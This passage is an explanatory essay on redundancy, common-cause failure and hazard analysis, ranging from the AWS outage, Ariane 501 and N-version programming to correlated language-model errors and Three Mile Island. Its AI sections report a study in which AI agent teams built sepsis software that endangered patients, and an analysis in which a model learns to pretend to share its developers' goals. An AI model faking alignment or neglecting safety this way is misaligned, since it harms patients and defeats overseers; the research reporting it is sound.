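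Engineers restored the addresses in about two and a half hours, but most of the affected services took up to another twelve hours to recover, and some customers' data-warehouse clusters were unavailable until early on 21 October. While DynamoDB was down, AWS's server-management system could not renew its leases on physical servers, which it needs before it can start new virtual machines on them. When DynamoDB came back, there were so many leases to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines to clear the queue.

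Fault detection then took working capacity out of service at AWS. The company's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, run automatic health checks and remove machines that fail them. Some new servers came into use before their network settings had arrived, so checks failed even where the equipment was healthy. Engineers fixed this by turning off the automatic removal.

AWS had also designed its customer support site to bypass an account system if that system failed to respond. During the outage the account system responded with invalid data, which the bypass was not designed to handle, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

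Graceful degradation worked better. When AWS's Lambda service, which runs customers' code on demand, was short of capacity, engineers delayed background jobs so that requests needing an immediate answer could run first. They cleared the backlog that afternoon.

AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the timing fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks. For the server-management system, it said it would add tests of the recovery process to its existing scale tests.

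## Why backups fail together

The formulas for voting and spares multiply the failure probabilities of separate units. If each of two pumps has a 0.001 chance of failing when needed, multiplying gives a one-in-a-million chance that both fail. This is valid only if the pumps fail independently, so that one pump's failure does not make the other's more likely. Two pumps that share a power cable, a maintenance crew or a basement that floods do not fail independently. When one cause makes several supposedly separate parts fail, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*.

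The *beta-factor model* is a simple way to include such failures in the calculation. It assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable all the units at once, and that the rest happen independently. If each unit fails with probability p, two units fail together with a probability of about:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The table uses p = 0.001.

| β | Chance that two units both fail | Chance that three units all fail |
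|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

If a tenth of failures are shared, both pumps are about a hundred times more likely to fail together than you would calculate by multiplying their separate failure probabilities. Almost all of the risk then comes from shared causes, so adding a third pump hardly helps. Moving the second pump to another building might reduce the risk much more.

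β is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare. With few records to use, engineers often rely on judgements about how separate and how different the units are. β also varies widely with the cause of failure, which a single value doesn't show. It is close to 0 for a worn bearing and close to 1 for a flood that reaches every pump.

A flood of this kind struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high swamped the site. Only one of the plant's 13 generators could still supply power. Most of the others were in basements. Two stood in a separate building and stayed dry, but the water flooded the switchgear that connected them to the reactors. The surviving generator was air-cooled, so it did not depend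 on the wrecked seawater pumps, and it kept two of the six reactors safe. Three of the other four melted down.

The 13 generators protected the plant well if one of them failed to start, but did very little to protect it against a wave that high. The plant's defences were designed for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 the operator, TEPCO, had calculated a possible height of 15.7 metres in an internal study but had not acted on it.

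### The same software twice

Identical units can also share a fault from the start, and the same conditions will then trigger it in all of them. Such a fault destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, on 4 June 1996. The rocket had two units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), they had identical hardware and software.

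About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the standby unit tried to convert a number into a format with a maximum value of 32,767. The number was larger, and the unit shut down. The active unit did the same 72 milliseconds later because it was running the same program on nearly the same measurements. That unit then sent a diagnostic code, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

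The number was related to the rocket's horizontal speed. The software came from Ariane 4, where the number had stayed small because that rocket picked up horizontal speed more slowly. The calculation had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because of an old requirement that let crews restart an interrupted countdown quickly, a feature they had used once, in 1989.

Engineers had considered this type of error. They found seven variables that could cause it but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three could never get too large. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this. Simulations of the complete flight could have exposed the mistake, but they used software stand-ins for the two units.

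Shutting down is a fail-stop response. It makes sense for a random hardware fault because a healthy backup can take over, but here the hardware of both units was healthy. The Board blamed a culture "of only addressing random hardware failures" and argued that engineers should assume software is faulty until they have shown otherwise. It also recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best available data (ESA, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*).

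### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

One remedy is to have different people write the backup's software. In *N-version programming*, N teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system votes on the outputs or, if there are only two programs, compares them. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Such systems cannot detect a mistake if both programs produce the same wrong output.

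In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a small missile-defence program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students had to work alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

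Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together. One from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times, and they failed together 325 times, when chance alone would have produced about two such cases.

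About half of the faults involved more than one program. Some were mistakes in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle they form at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point the program uses, and more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but can give a different result after the computer rounds the numbers.

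The programmers were students, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines, so the results might not carry over to large industrial projects. But the student with the most experience of real-time programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson said they had rejected the assumption of independent failures only for this one problem, and that N-version programming might still be worthwhile. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the experiment had done.

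Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how people who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Suppose a very large number of programmers write the same program, and let θ(x) be the proportion of their programs that fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives the overall chance of a joint failure:

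average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the chance of joint failure if failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and joint failures are more common than they would be under independence, however separately the programmers worked.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, a tenth of the programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the other 99%. A single program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. But both programs receive the same input. It is hard 1% of the time, and then both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Joint failures occur once in ten thousand inputs, a hundred times as often as independence would imply. This is close to the result for the pumps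 with β at 10%, because if one program has failed, the input must be hard, and the other program has a 10% chance of failing too.

### Making the versions differ

Voting still helps in this example. Three programs with a voter fail on 280 inputs in a million, compared with 1,000 for a single program. But if each hard input defeats 60% of programs instead of 10%, the majority is usually wrong on those inputs, and the three programs with a voter fail slightly more often than a single program.

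Knight and Leveson's published counts are enough to calculate how much voting would have helped in their experiment. The figures for three programs are averages over every possible set of three from the 27. A set counts as failing whenever at least two of its programs fail, even if their wrong answers differ.

| System | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Three programs with voting, using the measured joint failures | 37 |
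| Three programs with voting, if failures were independent | 1 |

On average, voting would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If failures had been independent, the factor would have been more than 600. An engineer who assumed independence would have expected the system to be over 30 times more reliable than it was.

The students' programs differed only by chance. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different development methods, and shows that this makes simultaneous failure less likely. The benefit comes from inputs that are hard with one method and easy with another. If, in the example above, a second method had trouble with a different 1% of inputs, programs written with the two methods would never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

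Nobody can be sure in advance that two methods have different weaknesses, and a mistake in the shared specification could still affect both. Knight and Leveson suggested copying hardware designers, who look for ways redundant parts could fail together and then change the design to prevent this.

### AI models as backups for each other

For a long time, cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, because writing N programs costs roughly N times as much as writing one. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made code much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of the same program. Developers also use one model to check the work of another. How much either practice helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

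Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. In a second set, of 349 models and questions with up to ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed.

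Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also make the best models look more alike than they are, since models that gave the same correct answer would all be marked wrong. But Kim and colleagues found the same pattern without an answer key. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then compared those ratings with their own. The measurements predate today's best models, which may be more alike or less alike.

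Shared mistakes weaken checking as well as voting. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked as correct wrong answers it would also have given. The overestimate was especially large for models from the same company as the grader.

A similar question arises about the methods developers use to make AI systems safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards, any one of which is enough to prevent harm, that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together. Under the beta-factor model with β at 10%, it would be about one in a hundred, no better than a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

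Dung and Mai then considered seven methods of *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to act as its developers intend, and seven conditions in which a method might fail. They judged that three relatively cheap methods could all fail under the same five conditions. One method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another on a different AI's ratings, and the third under the supervision of a weaker model. In one of the five conditions, the model learns early on to pretend to have its developers' goals.

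Other combinations looked better. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. *Representation engineering* finds and adjusts patterns of activity inside a model. Dung and Mai judge that only one of the seven conditions would defeat both methods, namely that training generalises dangerously to new situations. They call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than measurements of how often the methods fail together. It is also not yet clear that debate works in practice or that developers could combine it with current training methods.

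Copies of the same system are the most prone to failing together. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that if every autonomous weapon of one type can fail in the same way, large numbers of them could do so at once and attack their own side. Soldiers are more likely to make different mistakes at different times. The 27 students also shared some mistakes, but no test in that experiment made more than eight of their 27 programs fail, whereas 27 copies of one program would normally all fail on the same input.

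### Relying on the others

People who serve as backups have a weakness that backup pumps lack, because they know about each other. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), where he warned against simply adding guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and described three ways redundancy can backfire.

An extra part can cause a failure that spreads to the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes an example from Sagan in which 40% of an aircraft's engine failures, such as fires, also disable all the other engines. If each engine has a hypothetical 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing all power is 1% with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. Similarly, adding a guard can weaken security if the new recruit is secretly working for the attackers.

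Redundancy can also encourage people to take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation. His example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in January 1986. Its booster rockets had two rubber seals at a critical joint, with the second as a backup in case the first leaked. The night before the launch, managers at the boosters' manufacturer first supported a delay because of the cold. According to Sagan, they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. But the cold had stiffened both seals. Other accounts of the decision put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's rules for accepting risk.

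Finally, people may do less because they expect others to do the job, which Sagan calls "social shirking". In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had helped review the spacecraft.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) varies Sagan's assumptions to show that the effect of shirking depends on how strong it is. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead uses a proportional reduction of 15% or 5% per added guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

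| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, six guards are useless, which is hard to believe given how many sites employ large guard forces. Bunn noted that no public data showed which curve was right and proposed collecting some from mock attacks. He added that extra guards can make each guard more effective. Guards at some nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, but a larger force might stand and fight. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also argued that an earlier article in the same journal overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy.

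Researchers have since found something like shirking in teams of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as file editors. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of nine, all running on Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the software had to catch at least 95% of cases but stay within a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

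With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

Each team had a manager, which divided the work among eight coders. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice that it endangered patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Each coder had a module to build and tended to stay within that assignment even when it noticed a problem elsewhere, so the agents were not necessarily avoiding work. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assignment can be sensible, since an agent that ignores the limits of its task can also cause harm.

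Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Putting one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the software, was more effective. Combining this with a written safety specification from the manager worked best, and brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

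The evidence for this explanation was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation. Teams again did worse, but Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Every agent in a team also ran on the same model, so the coder in charge of safety could have missed the same problems as the coders it was checking.

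## Listing failures before they happen

Designers choose safe states and backups for the failures they expect, so a design's protection depends on how well they have listed the possible failures. *Hazard analysis* is the systematic search that produces this list. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) report in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* that industry uses over 100 methods, though analysts regularly apply only a few. Three well-known methods give different results when applied to the same level crossing.

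More than 400 accidents a year happen at level crossings in the European Union, according to *Towards the Coordination and Verification of Heterogeneous Systems with Data and Time* (2025). A train usually cannot stop in time for a car on the line, so the crossing has to clear the road before the train arrives. An automatic crossing on a two-track line might have a track circuit and a wheel-operated switch on each track, both of which detect approaching trains. A controller then flashes the warning lights and lowers the barriers, and raises the barriers when the train has gone. If the barriers lose power, they fall under their own weight.

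### Part by part

In *failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA, an analyst goes through a system's parts, asks how each could fail, and works out what would happen next. Two rows for the crossing might look like this.

| Part | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track circuit | Does not detect a train | Insulating film on the rails | Barriers may stay up as the train arrives | Add a wheel-operated switch |
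| Barrier motor | Loses power | Broken cable | Barriers fall and road traffic waits | Send an alarm to the maintenance crew |

Analysts often score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to deal with first. The track circuit might get 10 × 3 × 9, or 270, and the motor 2 × 3 × 1, or 6.

FMEA takes the parts list and the design as given and usually considers one failure at a time. It is good at finding single failures that the design does not handle, but it can easily miss two failures that are dangerous only in combination. It also leaves out hazards caused by a part that does exactly what its specification requires.

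### Back from the collision

*Fault tree analysis* starts with the accident. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile. The analyst asks what would have to be true for the accident to happen, then asks the same about each answer until the events are simple enough to stop. A small tree for the crossing might be:

- **Train hits a car**, which needs both:
  - a car on the crossing (C)
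  - no working warning, which needs any one of:
    - an undetected train, because the track circuit misses it (T) and the wheel switch misses it (W)
    - a controller that sends no commands (K)
    - barriers stuck up (B) and lights dark (L)

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of events that together cause the accident, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has three: {C, K}, {C, T, W} and {C, B, L}. C is not a failure, because cars use the crossing all day. K is therefore the only failure in the tree that can cause a collision without another failure.

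Suppose a car is in the way for one train in ten and each part fails for one train in a thousand. The set with the controller then has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per train, and each of the other sets has a probability of 1 in 10 million. A better barrier motor would hardly reduce the total probability, while a second controller might reduce it a great deal.

These figures assume that the parts fail independently. If one technician could miswire both detectors, that mistake would be another cut set with a single failure in it, but the analysis would include it only if the analyst thought to put it in the tree. Fault tree analysis takes the accident and the analyst's understanding of its causes as given, so it can find every minimal combination of the events in the tree, but none that involves an event the analyst left out.

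### Unsafe commands with nothing broken

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, disputes the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that some accidents are unavoidable. She developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands instead of broken parts. Analysts name the losses and hazards they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. They then ask when each command could be unsafe in any of four ways, and why a controller might give it anyway.

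| Kind of unsafe command | At the crossing |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | No "lower" as a train approaches |
| The controller gives a command that causes a hazard | "Raise" while a train is approaching |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | "Lower" when the train is five seconds away |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | "Flash the lights" ends before the train has passed |

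The second row leads to an accident that neither the FMEA rows nor the fault tree includes:

1. Train A approaches. The controller lowers the barriers and records that a train is present.
2. Train B approaches on the other track. The barriers are already down and the record already shows a train, so nothing changes.
3. Train A leaves. The controller clears the record and raises the barriers.
4. Cars start to cross in front of train B.

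No component has failed. The detectors reported both trains, the barriers moved as commanded, and the software followed its specification. But the specification provides one record for the whole crossing when it needs one for each track. An analyst who finds this would add the rule "raise the barriers only when both tracks are clear". That rule may not be enough, because if train B reaches its detector two seconds after train A leaves, the barriers will start to rise and then come down on a queue of moving cars. The controller therefore also needs earlier warning of the next train.

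*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) explains that STPA is based on the idea that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions among parts that are working as designed. A fault tree could include the two-train case if somebody thought of it, but STPA prompts the analyst to look for such interactions.

STPA takes the list of losses and the control diagram as given, so analysts won't check the commands of a controller missing from the diagram. It also depends on what the analysts know. At the crossing near Norwich, they would quickly have found "raise while a train is approaching" and traced it to lost detection, but they would still have needed to realise that the new trains' wheels cleaned less of the rail. Because STPA does not calculate probabilities, it can leave engineers with a long list and little guidance on which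 items matter most.

### How much the lists miss

Nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards to check an analysis against, so researchers compare different analyses of the same system. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues compared two analyses of a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five staff, matched by profession, worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA, and the other used a faster method in which facilitators ask "what if?" at each step.

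| | "What if?" (2 hours) | FMEA (6 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated most serious had a full match on the other list.

Potts and colleagues then estimated how many risks neither group had found, using a method biologists use to count wild animals. If partial matches count as half, the FMEA group found about 37% of the risks on the "what if?" list. If the 72 risks it found were also 37% of all the risks, the total would be about 195. A slightly refined formula gives 190. The two lists contain about 110 different risks, so about 80 would be on neither.

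This is probably an underestimate. The calculation assumes that the groups searched independently, but people tend to think of the same obvious risks, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Both lists largely omitted communication with other services, particularly patients' family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as a key problem. The diagram covered only tasks under the service's own control. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinics take blood. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the method.

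Different people and different amounts of time could explain some of the mismatch, but groups using the same method can also get different results. Two British hospital groups applied FMEA to the use of the same two antibiotics. Each listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 were on both lists.

The evidence on which method finds the most is mixed. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, rotating the methods among three groups. On average, STPA produced 44% of the software safety requirements that the students reported, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. These shares add up to 100%, so they compare the methods but don't measure what all three missed. STPA also took longer than FMEA, averaging 116 minutes compared with 94. It produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA in total, but about 10% more per minute of work.

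Teikari, in a 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT, noted that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional methods had missed. But Sulaman and others compared FMEA and STPA on a car's collision-avoidance system and found that the two methods gave similar results. It seems sensible to use more than one method, and there is little basis for choosing only one.

Expert teams can agree on the main hazards and still disagree widely about how likely they are. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine et al., 2002) compared seven teams' analyses of one ammonia storage plant. All seven identified the most important hazardous events, though their detailed scenarios differed substantially. The six teams that calculated probabilities also agreed on which accident in a shared set was least likely.

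Different teams' estimates of how often one 10-inch pipe at a plant would rupture ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years. Some of the difference came from basic choices, such as how much pipe to count (from 10 to 900 metres) and whether to allow for the hours when it was not in use. If the plant had ignored any event rarer than once in a million years, two teams would have dropped this pipe from the list and others would have kept it.

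### Language models as analysts

Language models can draft a hazard analysis in minutes, so engineers can produce many more of them, but the quality is uneven. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which analysts go through a plant drawing and ask what would happen if, for example, a pipe carried too much or too little. The models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. A worksheet can therefore closely resemble an expert's even when most of its scenarios are invalid.

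*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer AI models on 1,000 cases from the car industry. Each case involved a car producing drive force when it should not have, and included details such as the road layout, the weather and the speeds. The model had to describe the danger and then rate how often the situation arises, how bad the injuries could be and how easily people could avoid them. A standard table converts these ratings into a required safety level.

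The models almost always correctly named the people at risk. They did much worse on the chain of events leading to the accident, where the best score was 0.2 out of 1. The marking may partly explain the low scores. In one published example, the engineers' answer mentions a downhill road that is not in the printed scenario.

The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for predicting the safety level, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. A few simple hand-written rules scored 0.171. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made one dangerous mistake more common. Of the cases where engineers had required a special safety level, the models rated 41% as needing none, up from 15%.

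Each case supplied the malfunction, so the benchmark does not measure whether a model can find a failure that engineers have overlooked. Stronger models have come out since. Other tests have likewise found models more useful as assistants than as replacements for experts. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in the analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini produced unaided. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, developed a tool that has people review each stage. It took less expert effort than a traditional workshop but found less than experts working alone.

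Tetteh and colleagues tried to make a model more thorough with an STPA tool that creates a space for each of the four kinds of unsafe command, for every command in the control diagram. The model has to fill each space or explain why that kind does not apply. Models from five companies still listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. The model also draws the control diagram, so if it overlooks a controller, the tool creates no spaces for that controller's commands. Running several models and combining their lists might help, but it would help less if the models tend to overlook the same things.

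### Four kinds of unanticipated failure

An *unanticipated failure* is one that the design and its analysis did not provide for, whether or not somebody could have foreseen it. Sometimes people foresaw the failure but judged it negligible or did not fix it, and sometimes they could have foreseen it but did not look. A few failures could not have been foreseen with the knowledge of the time, and an adversary causes others. Listing more hazards helps with only some of these failures.

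Boeing had foreseen the failure that caused two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner. The aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated wrongly, but assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. It therefore rated the failure as less than catastrophic, which allowed it to use a design in which one faulty sensor could activate MCAS. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic.

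In October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 while the pilots were also dealing with other alarms. The crash killed all 189 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration then estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the 737 MAX fleet's lifetime. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same kind of failure, killing 157 people.

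This hazard was already on the list, so another workshop to list hazards would have done little good. Boeing needed to test the four-second assumption on ordinary pilots with all the alarms sounding, and someone needed authority to reopen the rating when a test pilot took too long. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and activates only once each time the nose pitches too high. People also knew of the danger in advance at Fukushima, where TEPCO had calculated the height of a possible tsunami, and at Dhahran in 1991, where a Patriot battery had a clock error.

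The American F-22 fighter had a fault that its developers could have found but apparently did not look for. In February 2007, several F-22s flying from Hawaii to Japan lost navigation, fuel readings and some communications as they crossed the international date line. They followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii, and engineers corrected the software within days. Public accounts do not include the exact programming mistake. But developers could have anticipated the jump in longitude at the date line, from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east. A simulated flight across it would probably have exposed the fault.

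A wider search can help find failures like this before they happen, using more teams, more methods, and tests at points where a number jumps or resets, such as midnight, the poles and the end of a leap year. Leveson (2006), in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, also recommends repeating the safety analysis for every change to a system. The Norwich near miss was arguably a failure of this kind, since the operator could have asked how a new fleet would affect the rails, though the answer was much less obvious than the position of the date line.

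In the late 1970s, memory chips began to lose single bits of data for no apparent reason. Engineers at Intel traced the errors to small amounts of radioactive material in the chips' packaging. Each bit was by then stored as such a small electric charge that a particle from this material could flip it. An analyst who went through a computer part by part a few years earlier, listing possible causes of wrong data, would hardly have included radioactive packaging.

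Designers can protect against a failure's effects even when nobody knows enough to predict its cause. Some computers already stored extra bits that let them detect and correct a wrong bit, whatever had flipped it. The track circuit likewise responds to anything that interrupts its current. Spare capacity and limits on how much damage a system can do also help without a correct prediction, and prompt reporting of odd behaviour helps people find the cause sooner. After Intel published its explanation, designers could have foreseen the same failure in a new design.

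Adversaries look for ways a system can fail and then cause those failures. In August 2023, saboteurs stopped more than 20 trains in north-western Poland by broadcasting a safety signal, three radio tones that make every train in range brake. Every part worked as designed, but the tones were public knowledge and the trains could not check who had sent them.

The probabilities in a fault tree are of little use against attackers, who can cause several failures together, pick the worst moment and try again if they fail. Attackers can also use a list of minimal cut sets to choose their targets. Designers therefore need to make systems check where commands come from, hire people to attack those systems, and keep revising the defences as attackers adapt. Checking commands can conflict with fail-safe design. If a train has to verify the origin of a stop order, the order is harder to forge, but a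 lost cryptographic key or a wrong clock might prevent a genuine order from stopping the train.

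## Whether some accidents are impossible to foresee

Better lists, tests and follow-up could have caught many of the failures described so far. Charles Perrow, the sociologist whose view Leveson disputes, argued that in some systems these measures will never be enough, however careful the designers and operators are. He called the accidents that still happen *normal accidents*, meaning that the system's structure makes them inevitable, even if they are rare.

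### Perrow's argument

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) bases its argument on two properties of a system. *Interactive complexity* means its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see. *Tight coupling* means the parts have so little slack between them that trouble in one passes quickly to the next. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, illustrates the difference with a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, since a crisis in the sociology department won't immediately disrupt physics. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple. If one station stops, the whole line stops, and everyone can see why. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

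The argument has five steps:

1. Every large system contains small faults at any given time, such as a sticking valve or an obscured warning light. Removing them all is impractical.
2. In a complex system, faults that are harmless separately can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot easily recognise.
3. In a tightly coupled system, the trouble spreads before the operators can work out what is happening.
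4. The two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. Complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise. Tight coupling calls for drilled responses that a central authority has worked out in advance. No organisation can do both fully.
5. Extra safeguards add parts, and with them new ways for parts to interact.

Perrow concluded that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident that good management could not have prevented. He recommended abandoning the systems that could cause the greatest catastrophes, scaling them back sharply, or redesigning them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

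A calculation with invented figures shows why the second step is plausible. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts, and each is out of order on one day in a thousand, independently of the others. Any particular set of four parts will be out of order together on one day in a trillion. But there are about 41 billion such sets, so at least four parts will be out of order at once on roughly one day in 50. Most of these combinations would do no harm, but an analyst cannot examine each of them to find the few that would.

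There are real examples of the fifth step. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Engineers had installed the piece as an extra safety feature, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011).

### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The outline below follows the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with some details from the presidential commission that investigated the accident.

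1. At about 4 a.m. the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. These generators carried heat away from the reactor. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but a reactor core goes on producing heat after a shutdown.
2. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left the valves on their pipes closed, so no water got through for eight minutes. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights that would have shown this.
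3. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. The valve should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.
4. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close. It did not measure the valve's position.
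5. No instrument showed the water level in the reactor vessel, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. Operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank, and that level was high.
6. Emergency pumps were adding water. The operators feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, so they cut back the flow. Later they also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate.
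7. The water in the vessel fell below the top of the core, which overheated and partly melted. Staff closed a second valve on the leaking pipe after 2 hours and 22 minutes.

The plant released only a little radiation, and the NRC reports no detectable effects on health.

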